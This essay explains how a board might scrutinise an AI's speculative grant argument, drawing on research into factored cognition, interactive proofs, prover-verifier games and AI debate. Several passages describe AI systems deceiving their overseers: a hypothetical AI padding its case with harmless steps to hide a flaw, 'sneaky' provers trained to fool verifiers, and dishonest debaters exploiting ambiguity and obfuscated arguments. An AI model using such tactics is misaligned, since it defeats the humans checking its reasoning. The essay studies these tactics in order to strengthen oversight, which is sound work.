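This makes a big difference to the foundation, because some of its steps more or less contain others. If some counterparts value landscapes (step 3), then counterparts exist (step 2), and so do agents beyond our reach (step 1). A board that multiplies all three scores counts the same doubt three times. Step 5 contains step 4 in the same way. The board decides step 9 for itself, and a proof assistant can certify step 10. That leaves steps 3, 5, 6, 7 and 8. If each of these is 90 percent likely given the ones before it, the whole argument comes to 59 percent, rather than the 35 percent the board would get by multiplying ten scores of 90 percent.

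### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to get through and gave him at best a 50 percent chance at each. By late March, Trump had passed four of them. By Silver's numbers, he then had a 25 percent chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 75 percent.

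Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* uses this case to illustrate an error that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named. One can make almost anything look improbable, including things that actually happen, by dividing it into enough stages. People tend to choose middling probabilities, so every extra stage drags the product down. They also find it hard to imagine how much they would have learned if the early stages had gone through. And they forget that there may be other routes to the same result. (Silver's last stage was a fight at the party convention, which never took place because Trump already had enough delegates.)

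Yudkowsky's conclusion that nobody should reason this way at all seems too strong, since the multiplication rule is true and some conclusions do need many things to go right. One of the estimates he criticized was Jeff Kaufman's breakdown of the chances that cryonics will work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman agreed that people can misuse the method, but defended it. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog made a similar defense after multiplying five stages to get a 2.6 percent chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI. He pointed out that people also make the opposite mistake, forgetting to multiply when an argument needs several things to be true.

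Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that people can say they are conditioning on the earlier stages without actually doing it. He imagined estimating humanity's chance of surviving superintelligent AI one year at a time. For a year like 2093, which nobody knows anything about, a 99 percent chance of survival feels like a modest guess. A hundred such guesses together imply a 63 percent chance of extinction, and that number comes almost entirely from the decision to divide the century into years.

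The board can make the same mistake in scoring step 7, the claim that distant agents would settle on roughly these terms. It should score this claim assuming that step 5 is true, meaning that the board's vote is evidence about agents with quite different values. In that case, abstract reasoning must shape decisions more than many people suppose, and distant agents are also more likely to reason their way to similar terms. Step 7 looks doubtful on its own, but it should get a higher score given step 5.

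The grant could also serve the board's aim without any counterparts, for instance if the basic science led to a cheap painkiller. That possibility matters less here because the board would then be funding medical research on ordinary grounds and should compare the grant with other medical research.

### A speculative argument that people have scored

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) split an argument for concern about AI into six premises and gave each a probability conditional on the earlier ones. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* collects the reviews solicited by Open Philanthropy, the funder he worked for. The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked 21 "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records, much the same questions.

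| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and understand strategy | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
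| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| **All six** | **about 5%** | **1%** |

Multiplying the superforecasters' median estimates for the six premises gives about 0.2 percent, but their median estimate for the whole argument was 1 percent. The two figures can differ even if nobody made a mistake, because the median for each premise may come from a different person. A board should therefore have each member combine their own scores before anyone averages the results.

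The other reviewers' totals ranged from 0.00002 percent to more than 77 percent. That range is too wide to give a group verdict, but the scores for single premises show where the reviewers disagreed. The philosopher David Thorstad had the lowest total, although he gave the first premise 75 percent, more than Carlsmith did. Almost all the difference between their totals came from the third premise, which Thorstad put at 0.1 percent, and the fifth, which he put at 0.5 percent. The highest total came from Nate Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He used a three-premise version of the argument, gave the premises 85, 95 and 95 percent, and added that these numbers were probably too low because he hadn't allowed properly for the multiple-stage fallacy.

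A board could copy Rohin Shah, who reports in the Alignment Newsletter that he filled in his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's. He got 3 percent, then decided he had scored one premise too low and moved to about 4 percent.

Carlsmith warned readers not to put much weight on the exact numbers. With pessimistic and optimistic inputs, his total ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood. In 2022 he raised that estimate to over 10 percent. To check whether the number of premises affected the result, he rewrote the argument with three premises and again got about 5 percent. He admits this is weak evidence, because he was used to thinking in six premises and had tried to keep the versions consistent. He also noted that using fewer premises can hide how much must be true for the conclusion to hold.

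The exercise is a decent model for the board, but Carlsmith's task was easier. He chose 2070 so that many readers could expect to see his premises confirmed or refuted, whereas nobody will ever see that happen for step 5. He also only had to estimate a probability, while the board has to choose an amount of money. A failed step can change the right amount or turn a gain into a loss.

### A sensitivity test on the $10 million

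The AI's figure came from the square-root model, with *p* set to one quarter and every agent's choice fully correlated with the board's. To test how much DiGiovanni's objection matters, we can let *r* be the correlation with those agents divided by the correlation with agents who share the board's values, and keep everything else the same.

If everyone gives a share *x* to the other side's values, approval changes the relief of suffering that the board should expect from each agent, on average, by

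0.75 × (√(1 − *x*) − 1) + 0.25 × *r* × √*x*

The first part is what the board's own side gives up. The second is what the other side contributes, scaled down by *r*. Setting *r* to one tenth and *x* to 10 percent gives:

- given up: 0.75 × (0.949 − 1) = −0.0385
- received: 0.25 × 0.1 × 0.316 = 0.0079
- total: −0.0306

With no compromise, the board expects 0.75 per agent, so approving the full $10 million loses about 4 percent. The best share of the budget is *r*² / (9 + *r*²). When *r* is one tenth, that is 0.01 / 9.01, or 0.11 percent. On a $100 million budget, cutting one correlation to a tenth therefore reduces the best grant from $10 million to about $0.11 million, a ninetieth as much.

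| *r* | Best grant | Gain from the best grant | Effect of giving $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million | 5.4% | +5.4% |
| 1/2 | $2.7 million | 1.4% | +0.1% |
| 1/3 | $1.2 million | 0.6% | −1.6% |
| 1/10 | $0.11 million | 0.06% | −4.1% |
| 0 | nothing | none | −5.1% |

(These figures set the correlation with like-minded agents at one. If it were half that, the gains and losses would halve, and the best grants would stay the same.)

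The $10 million grant breaks even when *r* is about 0.49. Finnveden's tentative guess for distant civilizations is one third, which is too low, so the AI needs a reason to think the true figure is higher.

The table also shows how to use a probability for step 5. Suppose there is a 35 percent chance that the correlation is just as strong with agents who have other values, and a 65 percent chance that it is zero. Because gains and losses in this model change in a straight line with *r*, this has the same effect as an *r* of 0.35. The board's best grant would then be about $1.3 million. Approving the $10 million would be a mistake, and so would rejecting every grant because 35 percent is less than half.

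Varying one input at a time can mislead, though. With logarithmic returns and *r* still at one tenth, the best grant is $3.2 million. Granting the full $10 million gains about 2.5 percent if the budget is a billion times the smallest useful amount, but loses slightly if the budget is only a hundred times that amount. So whether the grant helps depends on the correlation and the returns together.

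### When the stakes swamp the probabilities

Doubts about step 5 shrink the grant, but doubts about step 1 hardly matter under expected value, which weights each outcome by its probability. One unit here is the relief that a full $100 million budget buys in the square-root model. If there are no counterparts, approving the grant loses 0.05 units. If there are a billion, all fully correlated with the board, it gains 0.04 units for each, or 40 million units. If the board thinks there is only a 1 percent chance that they exist, the expected gain is about 400,000 units. The expected gain would still be positive if that chance were one in 100 million.

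This is a wager in the style of Blaise Pascal, who argued that even a small chance of an infinite reward is a reason to believe in God. *Three wagers for multiverse-wide superrationality* (Treutlein, 2018) outlines three wagers for the claim that acausal cooperation should guide what people do. The evidentialist's wager applies the same kind of reasoning to step 6.

Large stakes multiply losses as well as gains. If *r* is one tenth, a 1 percent chance of a billion counterparts gives the grant an expected loss of about 300,000 units. An AI that responds to a question about correlation by citing the size of the universe hasn't answered the question, and a larger universe makes the answer matter more.

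Even where the sign is clear, many people distrust this kind of reasoning. In "Pascal's mugging", a stranger asks for $5 and promises to use magical powers to save an unimaginable number of lives. He can always name a number large enough to outweigh the small probability that he is telling the truth. Philosophers call a decision rule *fanatical* if it will always give up a modest, certain good for a tiny chance of something good enough. Maximizing expected value is fanatical if there is no limit to how good an outcome can be.

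The case for following it anyway starts with small trades. A 99 percent chance of relieving ten times as much suffering seems better than a certainty of relieving the original amount. Cutting the probability by another 1 percent to relieve ten times as much again seems better still. After a thousand such trades, the chance of success is about one in 23,000, and the amount of suffering relieved has a thousand extra zeros. Anyone who wants to stop along the way has to say which trade is a mistake, which is hard because all the trades look alike.

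The obvious fixes have problems of their own. A company that ignored any risk below one in a million could ignore a one-in-two-million risk of killing each of its 20 million customers, though it should expect to kill ten of them. One could instead cap how good or bad an outcome can be, but near the cap it would hardly matter whether another billion people suffered. A cap would also invalidate the additive model that produced the AI's $10 million. Yudkowsky, in *Pascal's Muggle*, considers giving the mugger's claim a probability so small that no promise can make up for it. But one would then have to keep disbelieving the mugger even after he made a giant silhouette appear in the sky.

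The case against always following expected value is partly practical. A board that did so would let its least certain estimates determine its decisions, and any adviser could win any argument by claiming that the universe is larger.

Defenders of ECL accept this objection for someone who is nearly certain of CDT, but the FAQ *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* rejects it where there are many weak, fairly independent links to counterparts. That reply doesn't help with steps 1 and 6, which are true for all the counterparts or for none. But neither step is as improbable as the mugger's story, since cosmologists take a very large universe seriously and a sizable minority of philosophers would take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem.

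One could also wager the other way and act as if the world were small, where it is at least possible to tell good choices from bad. If the universe is vast and our choices are evidence about all of it, we may have no idea what those choices indicate overall. The FAQ expresses discomfort with this wager too, because anyone who always assumed a world they could understand would have to make many other strange bets.

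### When a step supports only a range

So far each step has had a single probability, but nobody has good grounds for saying that *r* is 0.3 rather than 0.4. Some philosophers think that a person in this position should use *imprecise probabilities*, which means working out the result for every value consistent with the evidence. If *r* could be anything from 0.1 to 1, the result of the $10 million grant ranges from a 4.1 percent loss to a 5.4 percent gain.

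The verdict depends on how we average over the range of *r*. If all values in the range are equally likely, the average is 0.55 and the grant gains about 0.7 percent. If all orders of magnitude are equally likely, the average is 0.39 and the grant loses about 1 percent. The evidence doesn't settle which assumption to use.

Without an average, the board needs a rule for choosing between options when each has a range of results. Under a permissive rule, an option is acceptable unless another option does better at every value in the range. Neither the $10 million grant nor a refusal does better at every value, so comparing the two gives the board no reason to prefer one. Under a cautious rule, the board picks the option whose worst result is least bad, which favors refusal over the $10 million grant.

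A well-known drawback of imprecise probabilities is that they can lead the board to turn down a guaranteed gain. Suppose the probability of step 5 could be anything from 10 to 90 percent, and someone offers the board two bets. The first wins $3 if step 5 is true and loses $2 if it is false. The second wins $3 if step 5 is false and loses $2 if it is true. Each bet could have a positive or a negative expected value, so the permissive rule allows the board to turn down the first and then the second, even though accepting both would guarantee $1. A defender can answer that the board should consider the bets as a pair, but the board can do that only if it knows the second bet is coming.

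A range of values for *r* can still rule out some options. In the square-root model, any grant below roughly $0.44 million does better than refusal at every *r* from one tenth to one. A grant of $0.11 million, for example, gains between 0.06 and about 1 percent. This result assumes that nobody else has funded the cause, which isn't true of landscapes. It also depends on the bottom of the range. If the evidence allows an *r* of zero, no grant beats refusal across the whole range, because every grant loses something at zero.

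## Giving single steps to non-expert reviewers

So far the board has judged every step itself, but it could give each step to a different person, who wouldn't have to follow the rest of the argument. Someone who only checks whether step 8 follows from the earlier steps doesn't need an opinion about cosmology. If she has never heard of the grant, a fondness for landscapes can't lead her to approve the step either.

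Researchers call this *factored cognition*. Ought (2018), a research organization that worked on the idea for years, described dividing difficult questions into small, mostly self-contained pieces that people can supervise without knowing the big picture. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. Suppose someone has 15 minutes to answer a question about a branch of physics she has never heard of. She will probably fail. But suppose she can hand out 100 tasks to very fast copies of herself, who each have 15 minutes and can delegate in the same way. Nobody in this hierarchy ever thinks for more than 15 minutes, and it is an open question which problems the hierarchy could solve. Not every problem necessarily divides well, and a single piece that no outsider can judge may leave the whole question unsettled.

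### An experiment with film reviews

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, published by Ought in January 2020, tested the idea on arguments about film reviews. An expert read a review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then built an argument tree, with subclaims supporting the main claim and quotations from the review supporting each subclaim. A second expert added quotations that counted against each step.

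The judges hadn't read the review. Each saw one step and gave the probability that a subclaim was true given the quotations, or that the main claim was true if all the subclaims were. At least four people judged each step, and Ought accepted a tree only if its weakest step passed.

The analysis covers 2,722 judgments and 49 trees, 24 with true main claims and 25 with false ones. Participants made some of the judgments without seeing any evidence for the claim, and did no better than chance on those.

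Ought had to choose how to combine several people's scores for a step and what combined score to require. The table shows the results for two-level trees. Precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that were accepted.

| A step passes if | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| roughly the lowest score is above 23% | 91% | 42% |
| roughly the lowest score is above 29% | 90% | 38% |
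| the score a quarter of the way up from the lowest is above 50% | 60% | 50% |
| the middle score is above 75% | 60% | 25% |

Ought chose the settings in the top row after seeing the data, to maximize recall while keeping precision above 80 percent. With those settings, the judges accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. One more false acceptance would have lowered precision from 91 to 83 percent. The 60 percent precision in the lower rows is not much better than the roughly 49 percent that accepting trees at random would have given.

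The settings mattered so much because the judges disagreed widely about the same steps. They also tended to believe what they read, and the average score for most steps was above 50 percent even when the claim was false. The rule in the top row avoids this problem by giving each judge something close to a veto instead of using averages. A two-level tree had about 32 judgments, and nearly every one had to be above 23 percent.

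Vetoes block a larger share of sound arguments as arguments get longer. The two-level trees had about four steps each. If the steps of true claims passed independently and at equal rates, each had about an 81 percent chance of passing, and a sound ten-step argument would pass only about 12 percent of the time.

Ought acknowledged that its own employees wrote the claims and the trees, and that some participants judged several steps of the same tree. Simpler trees, in which quotations supported the main claim directly, reached 82 percent precision and 36 percent recall with their own best settings, so the experiment didn't show that the extra level helped.

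### What single-step judges missed

Ought examined nine false claims that passed under the settings in the third row. In eight of them, the judges had not noticed that some key evidence was missing.

One of the false claims was that Ebert was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world although China had banned the film. He was actually excited by the film's artistic treatment of history. According to the subclaims, he emphasized the film's politics and its criticism of Chinese Communism, and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban. Together, these seem to support the false claim. The second expert could reply only with quotations, so they could not show that a statement was missing from the text.

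Short extracts caused trouble even when the review contained the evidence. One of Ebert's reviews described some activists as "kids" and "brats", which could mean high-school students. He meant immature adults, but the clues were scattered through perhaps 5,000 characters, and a rebuttal had room for about 200. Some true claims failed similarly, because a whole paragraph can show that a reviewer likes a film without containing a quotable sentence of praise.

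The AI's original paragraph had a similar gap because it left out step 5, about agents with *other* values. A critic who could only quote the paragraph would have had trouble pointing this out, so the board should let critics write objections in their own words. Ought proposed the same change but hadn't tested it.

Dividing the work also makes it harder to notice when a word changes meaning between steps. One reviewer might pass step 4 because she takes "counterpart" to mean a near-copy of the board, while another passes step 5 because he takes it to mean anyone who has considered the argument. Each step could be correct as its reviewer read it, and the argument would still fail. Shared definitions help, but they give each reviewer more to read.

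Ought later applied the idea to programs made of many small language-model tasks. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes a developer who finds the step that went wrong, improves it and tries again. This raised the accuracy of a program that identifies the placebo used in a clinical trial from 25 to 65 percent. The developer always had the correct answers to compare with, but the foundation's board won't have them. The paper also cites a finding that when language models of the time answered every part of a compound question correctly, they still got the whole question wrong in about 40 percent of cases.

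### Checking a random sample

Ought needed about 32 judgments for a four-step argument, so a board might prefer to check only some of the steps. Suppose the AI divides its case into 40 small steps, one of which is flawed, and the board picks ten at random and gives each to a different reviewer. The sample includes the flawed step 25 percent of the time. If the reviewer who gets that step spots the flaw 70 percent of the time, the review catches it only 17.5 percent of the time.

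Reviewers also sometimes fail good steps. If they do so 5 percent of the time, a sound argument passes all ten checks with probability 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. The flawed argument passes about 50 percent of the time, so a pass gives the board very little evidence that an argument is sound. The last column below assumes, as in an earlier example, that one in five arguments submitted for review is sound.

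| Review | Judgments | Sound argument passes | Flawed argument passes | Chance that an approved argument is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten random steps, one reviewer each | 10 | 60% | 50% | 23% |
| All 40 steps, one reviewer each | 40 | 13% | 4% | 44% |
| All 40 steps, three reviewers each, majority decides | 120 | 75% | 16% | 53% |

Using three reviewers prevents most of the wrongful failures here. But the figures hold only if reviewers make mistakes independently. If the flaw is a missing premise, as in many of Ought's trees, all three may miss it for the same reason.

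An AI that wanted to hide a flaw could also pad the argument with harmless steps. If the argument grew to 80 steps, ten random checks would catch the flaw less than 9 percent of the time. For the ten-step version of the foundation's case, there is little reason to sample rather than check every step.

### A guarantee against false acceptance

In computer science, an interactive proof is a procedure in which a weak checker questions a powerful but untrusted prover. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) adapts this to a fallible person questioning an AI. The claim stays fixed. In each round, the person picks something to check, the AI supplies the details, and the person carries out the check. The review ends in rejection if any check fails or the rounds run out. The number of rounds is limited because people get tired.

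The main example is a conference schedule that an AI says has no conflicts. The organizer lists every requirement, such as that no speaker is in two places at once, and picks one at random to check. If Lee's keynote runs from 10:00 to 10:30 and Lee's panel starts at 10:15, the schedule fails that requirement whatever the AI says. If there are 100 requirements and the schedule contains a conflict, each draw has at least a 1 percent chance of picking a requirement that the schedule fails.

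Each check needs two numbers, both fixed in advance:

- ***q***, the highest chance that a false claim passes the check when the person carries it out correctly. For the schedule, *q* is 99 percent.
- ***c***, the lowest chance that the person does carry it out correctly.

Together they limit how often a false claim can pass a check in practice to 1 − *c*(1 − *q*). If *c* is 90 percent, the limit for the schedule is 99.1 percent.

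A running score combines the results of the checks. It starts at 1. Each pass divides it by the limit on how often a false claim can pass that check, and a failure sets it to zero. For example, if a false claim can pass at most half the time, each pass doubles the score. A false claim's score can't grow on average, because the risk of falling to zero at least offsets the gain from passing. A board that approves only at a score of 20 therefore accepts a false claim at most one time in 20, or 5 percent of the time. This holds even if the AI is dishonest and adapts its answers to the questions.

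The price is a large number of checks. With a limit of 99.1 percent, the organizer needs 332 passes in a row to reach 20. If the board's 40-step argument had to meet the same standard, with the 70 percent recognition rate from above, it would need 170 passes. A sound argument would survive that many checks about one time in 6,000 if reviewers wrongly failed 5 percent of good steps. (Both figures assume that the same item can come up again. Checking every item once would be quicker, but it needs its own error analysis.)

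The organizer can mix random draws with questions about entries that look suspicious, but only the random draws count toward the guarantee. If a fifth of the checks are random, the number of passes needed for the schedule rises to 1,663.

Several small checks can still do better than one large one. Suppose an AI multiplies two tables of numbers, each with 20 rows and 20 columns, and a person wants to check the result. She could redo the whole multiplication, which would expose any error if she made no mistakes herself. In Zhang and colleagues' example, she gets it right 93.8 percent of the time, so she could miss a wrong result up to 6.2 percent of the time, which is above the target of 5 percent.

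Alternatively, she could pick a random list of zeros and ones, multiply both sides of the claimed equation by it, and compare the results. This is far less work, and a wrong result fails at least half the time. With five such checks, a wrong result passes at most 3.3 percent of the time, and a correct one still passes at least 91.1 percent of the time. Four checks would let too many wrong results through, and six would lower the guaranteed pass rate for correct results below the 90 percent target.

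The small checks have an advantage only if they are *much* easier, because the person puts less effort into each one and each is another chance to reject a true claim. If the full multiplication were half as demanding as Zhang and colleagues assumed, checking it alone would meet both targets. Their figures for human reliability are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

No human took part in the paper's simulations either. One AI model defended answers to difficult science questions, and another decided whether to accept them. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was told to defend a wrong answer, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted it in 6 to 9 percent of runs. On a harder set of questions, where Sonnet wasn't told to defend wrong answers, Haiku accepted 32 percent of Sonnet's wrong first answers and only 25 percent of its right ones. These runs didn't use the random checks or the running score,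 so they are evidence about how AI reviewers behave in conversation, not about the guarantee.

### Which parts of the foundation's case qualify

The guarantee covers only claims with a definite truth value, and only checks with a known chance of exposing an error. Zhang and colleagues exclude contested judgments and questions about what people prefer, so the guarantee applies to rather little of the foundation's case.

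| Part of the case | Definite truth value? | Known chance of exposing an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Steps 1–3: the counterparts and their values | Yes, once the terms are clear | No, there are no records to compare with |
| Steps 4 and 5: the correlations | Doubtful for agents who are merely similar | No |
| Step 6: whether correlation should count | Disputed | No |
| Step 7: the choice of bargaining rule | Disputed | No |
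| Steps 7 and 8: the arithmetic, given a rule and inputs | Yes | Yes |
| Step 9: what the board cares about | A matter of the board's values | No |
| Step 10: whether it follows from 6, 8 and 9 | Yes | Yes, with a proof assistant |

Even for the arithmetic, the chance of exposing an error depends on its size. Suppose the AI wrongly says that 20 percent is the best share to give in the square-root model with a probability of one quarter, where the correct answer is 10 percent. A board member could draw a share at random and see whether it gives a better result. Any share between 3.2 and 20 percent does, so each draw exposes the error about 17 percent of the time. If the AI had said 11 percent, a draw would expose the error only about 2 percent of the time. (It would be easier to redo the calculation, but the same trick works for models that are too complicated for that.)

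Non-experts can also check the AI's citations. The board can list every factual claim that the AI attributes to a source, draw some at random, and have reviewers check them against the sources. This tests whether the AI reported its sources correctly, but the sources may still be wrong.

The schedule has another advantage over an argument because every possible conflict breaks at least one requirement on the organizer's list. An argument can fail because of a premise that nobody wrote down, and no number of random draws from the written steps will reveal it.

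The board could plant flaws in some steps to replace the 70 and 5 percent with measured figures. But Zhang and colleagues require a guaranteed minimum, and an average from this test wouldn't provide one, because an AI could word a step to be unusually hard to check.

### Training an AI to write checkable arguments

Reviewers would make fewer mistakes if the AI wrote more clearly, and researchers have tried to train models to do so. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first rewarded a model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems. The model became more accurate, but it started solving each problem in several ways at once, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. As training went on, people who had 45 seconds to judge a solution got slower and less accurate.

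Kirchner and colleagues then trained the model together with a much smaller model, the verifier, which learned to predict whether a solution was correct. They rewarded the large model for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. After each round, they retrained the verifier on the new solutions.

Seventy-five participants made 15,983 judgments of the results. Over the rounds, people got better and faster at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, these solutions were about as easy to judge as those of the original model, which had learned from human-written mathematics, and they were correct more often.

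The sneaky solutions got better too. One example from late in training involved 1,150 square feet of wall and paint that covers 400 square feet per gallon. The model divided 1,150 by 400, got 3.25 instead of 2.875, and charged for four gallons when three were enough. In a small pilot study, which had design flaws, people became worse at spotting such errors as training went on.

Training for clarity also made the model less accurate, an effect called the "legibility tax". Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report that the model trained for checkability was 60 percent accurate, compared with 80 percent for the one trained only for correctness. They avoid the tax by leaving the problem-solving model alone and training a second model to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form. In their tests with small models, the rewritten solutions were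 correct 56.9 percent of the time, almost the same as the originals, compared with 22.3 percent for their version of the older method. They didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. The second model also keeps the original answer even when it is wrong, so a board would get a clearer version of the same proposal, including any mistakes.

Current reasoning models don't reliably become clearer as they become more capable. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weaker models part of a stronger model's reasoning and measured how often they could then reach the right answer. Among 12 models, the more accurate ones tended to produce slightly less useful reasoning. The most accurate, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked second to last for usefulness, although Kimi K2 Thinking, one of the next most accurate, ranked first.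 *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) reports that training only for correct answers made reasoning harder to follow, while training with several "listener" models kept it readable. In that study an AI rated how readable the reasoning was, and neither study used human readers.

All the training methods that rewarded correct answers needed an answer key, and acausal arguments don't have one. Kirchner and colleagues hope that habits of clear writing learned on mathematics will carry over to subjects without known answers, but they trained on only one set of problems and couldn't test this. Without a key, the obvious alternative is to reward the AI only for convincing a verifier. The researchers tried this on the mathematics problems, stopping each round once fewer than 20 percent of the model's answers were correct. Some verifiers became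 hard to fool after several rounds, but only because the researchers kept retraining them on solutions already marked right or wrong.

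## Having two AIs debate the argument

In Ought's film experiment, reviewers often accepted false claims because nobody had pointed out what was missing. In a debate, a second AI does this. It looks for the weakest part of the first AI's case, and the board judges only the point on which the two end up disagreeing.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the method as a way to train AIs on questions that people can't judge unaided. In its simplest form, it works like this:

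1. Two AIs see the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which AI gave the most true, useful information.
5. One AI's gain is the other's loss, so each tries to win.

The method assumes that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as something to test, since it may be true of only some subjects.

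### Why one branch might be enough

In their example, Alice argues that someone should go to Alaska on vacation, and Bob argues for Bali. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening after any of these statements might have chosen wrongly. The debate should therefore end only when one side concedes that nothing more it could say would change the judge's mind.

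Neither debater mentions the beaches or the weather. A complete case for either destination would be a large tree of points, replies and replies to those replies, but the judge sees only one path through it. If Bob had a better objection, he would have used it, so his choice is evidence that the objections he left out are no stronger. Similarly, a novice who can't judge a single move in the board game Go can watch two professionals finish a game and count the score.

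Debate can save the judge a lot of work. Suppose Alice says there are 78,500 primes below one million, which is two too many. She must also say how many there are in each half of the range. At least one of those figures is wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in two and gives a figure for each part, and they repeat the process. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

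In theory, a judge who can make only quick checks could settle any problem in a very large class called PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly. With one AI presenting evidence unopposed, the same judge could settle only problems whose answers come with a short proof. But perfect play can require unlimited computing power. In a modest experiment by Irving and colleagues, a program had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9 percent of the time when an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing them.

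In the foundation's case, an opponent would probably attack step 5 rather than the size of the universe, arguing that the board's vote is evidence mainly about agents who share its values. If the board agreed, the argument would fail even if the other nine steps were sound. A reviewer who checked one step at random would have had only a one-in-ten chance of picking step 5. Refuting one piece of evidence shouldn't be enough to defeat an argument that combines many weak pieces. For such arguments, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater who made it overstated its confidence.

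A debate also has to end at something the judge can check. They note that debating how a coin landed would be useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. The judge will never see the counterparts either, so a debate about the first three steps of the foundation's case can end only at indirect evidence.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Bob could win the argument about primes because he could tell which half of the range Alice had miscounted. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes what happens when an honest debater can't locate the error. They tested debate with human debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions, and found that dishonest debaters had several ways to avoid losing, some of which could be remedied. For example, a debater could say something ambiguous and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. With AI debaters, one can save a copy of the debater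 when it makes a statement and let the opponent question the copy, which has no record of the rest of the debate. The foundation's board could use this method to find out what its AI meant by "counterpart" in step 2.

They found no remedy for *obfuscated arguments*, long arguments with a fatal flaw that neither debater can find. In their simplest example, the debaters disagree about whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, has smaller prime factors. The honest debater says it does. A quick test shows that such factors exist without finding them, and she can prove the test is reliable. The dishonest debater says there are none, because there are none below a certain size and none above it. One of his two claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which unless she can factor the number, which is far harder than running the test.

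The dishonest debater can then say the same about the honest debater's proof, that it contains a mistake somewhere but he doesn't know where, so the judge hears the same complaint from both sides. Any step the judge checks in the honest argument will be correct, but after both sides have divided their arguments many times, almost any step he checks in the dishonest one will be correct too.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would fool anyone, since the honest debater could explain that a mistake in her short proof would be easy to find. They were more worried by debates on physics questions about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string, where they found that dishonest debaters could produce arguments that looked much like honest ones. Honest arguments could also be long. They wrote out parts of two, and less than half of each came to about 30 claims. The judge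 often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a claim for the honest side to win.

Barnes and Christiano trace the problem to a difference between how experts know things and how they can prove them to other people. A physicist may be rightly confident of an answer because of concepts and instincts she built up over years. To convince a layperson, she has to replace these with a long chain of simple steps, and her instincts may not help her find a mistake in it. They conclude that we can trust an argument only if it is small enough for someone to find a single flaw, or robust enough to hold despite a few.

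The foundation's argument isn't robust, because a single false step would make it fail. It has only ten steps, but steps 5 and 8 would have to be much longer before a board of doctors and accountants could judge every part. Some members will probably feel that the argument must be wrong somewhere, even though they can't say where. That feeling doesn't show that the argument is flawed, because people can have it about a correct proof whose conclusion they dislike, as well as when they are honest debaters facing an obfuscated argument.

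### Asking for probabilities instead of a flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that a debater can win without locating the flaw. The *prover*, Alice, divides her claim into subclaims, and the *estimator*, Bob, gives a probability for each. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach something the human judge can decide. Alice scores points if Bob was wrong in the direction she named and loses points if he was wrong in the other. In each round, Bob's new probabilities are also compared with the one he gave earlier for the claim that the subclaims are meant to support.

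Suppose Alice divides a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Under the usual rules, Bob has to attack one of them, and nine times in ten he picks a true one and loses. Under the new rules, he can say that each subclaim is 90 percent likely but that they aren't all true. If Alice says one of his probabilities is too low, she gains 0.1 points when the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false, so on average she gets 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. She also averages zero if she says it is too high, so she gains nothing by hiding the flaw.

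If all ten subclaims are true and Alice knows it, Bob's 90 percent figures are too low, and she gains 0.1 points whichever subclaim she picks.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things about this game. First, an honest prover can always win if it knows the answers to its subclaims and its argument is *stable*. Second, an honest estimator can keep a dishonest prover from benefiting, even if the prover's argument is unstable, without needing much more computing power than the prover has. Both results are about rewards, which over many debates should teach the AIs to answer correctly. But the foundation's board has only one grant to decide, and the results don't guarantee that the judge is right in any one debate.

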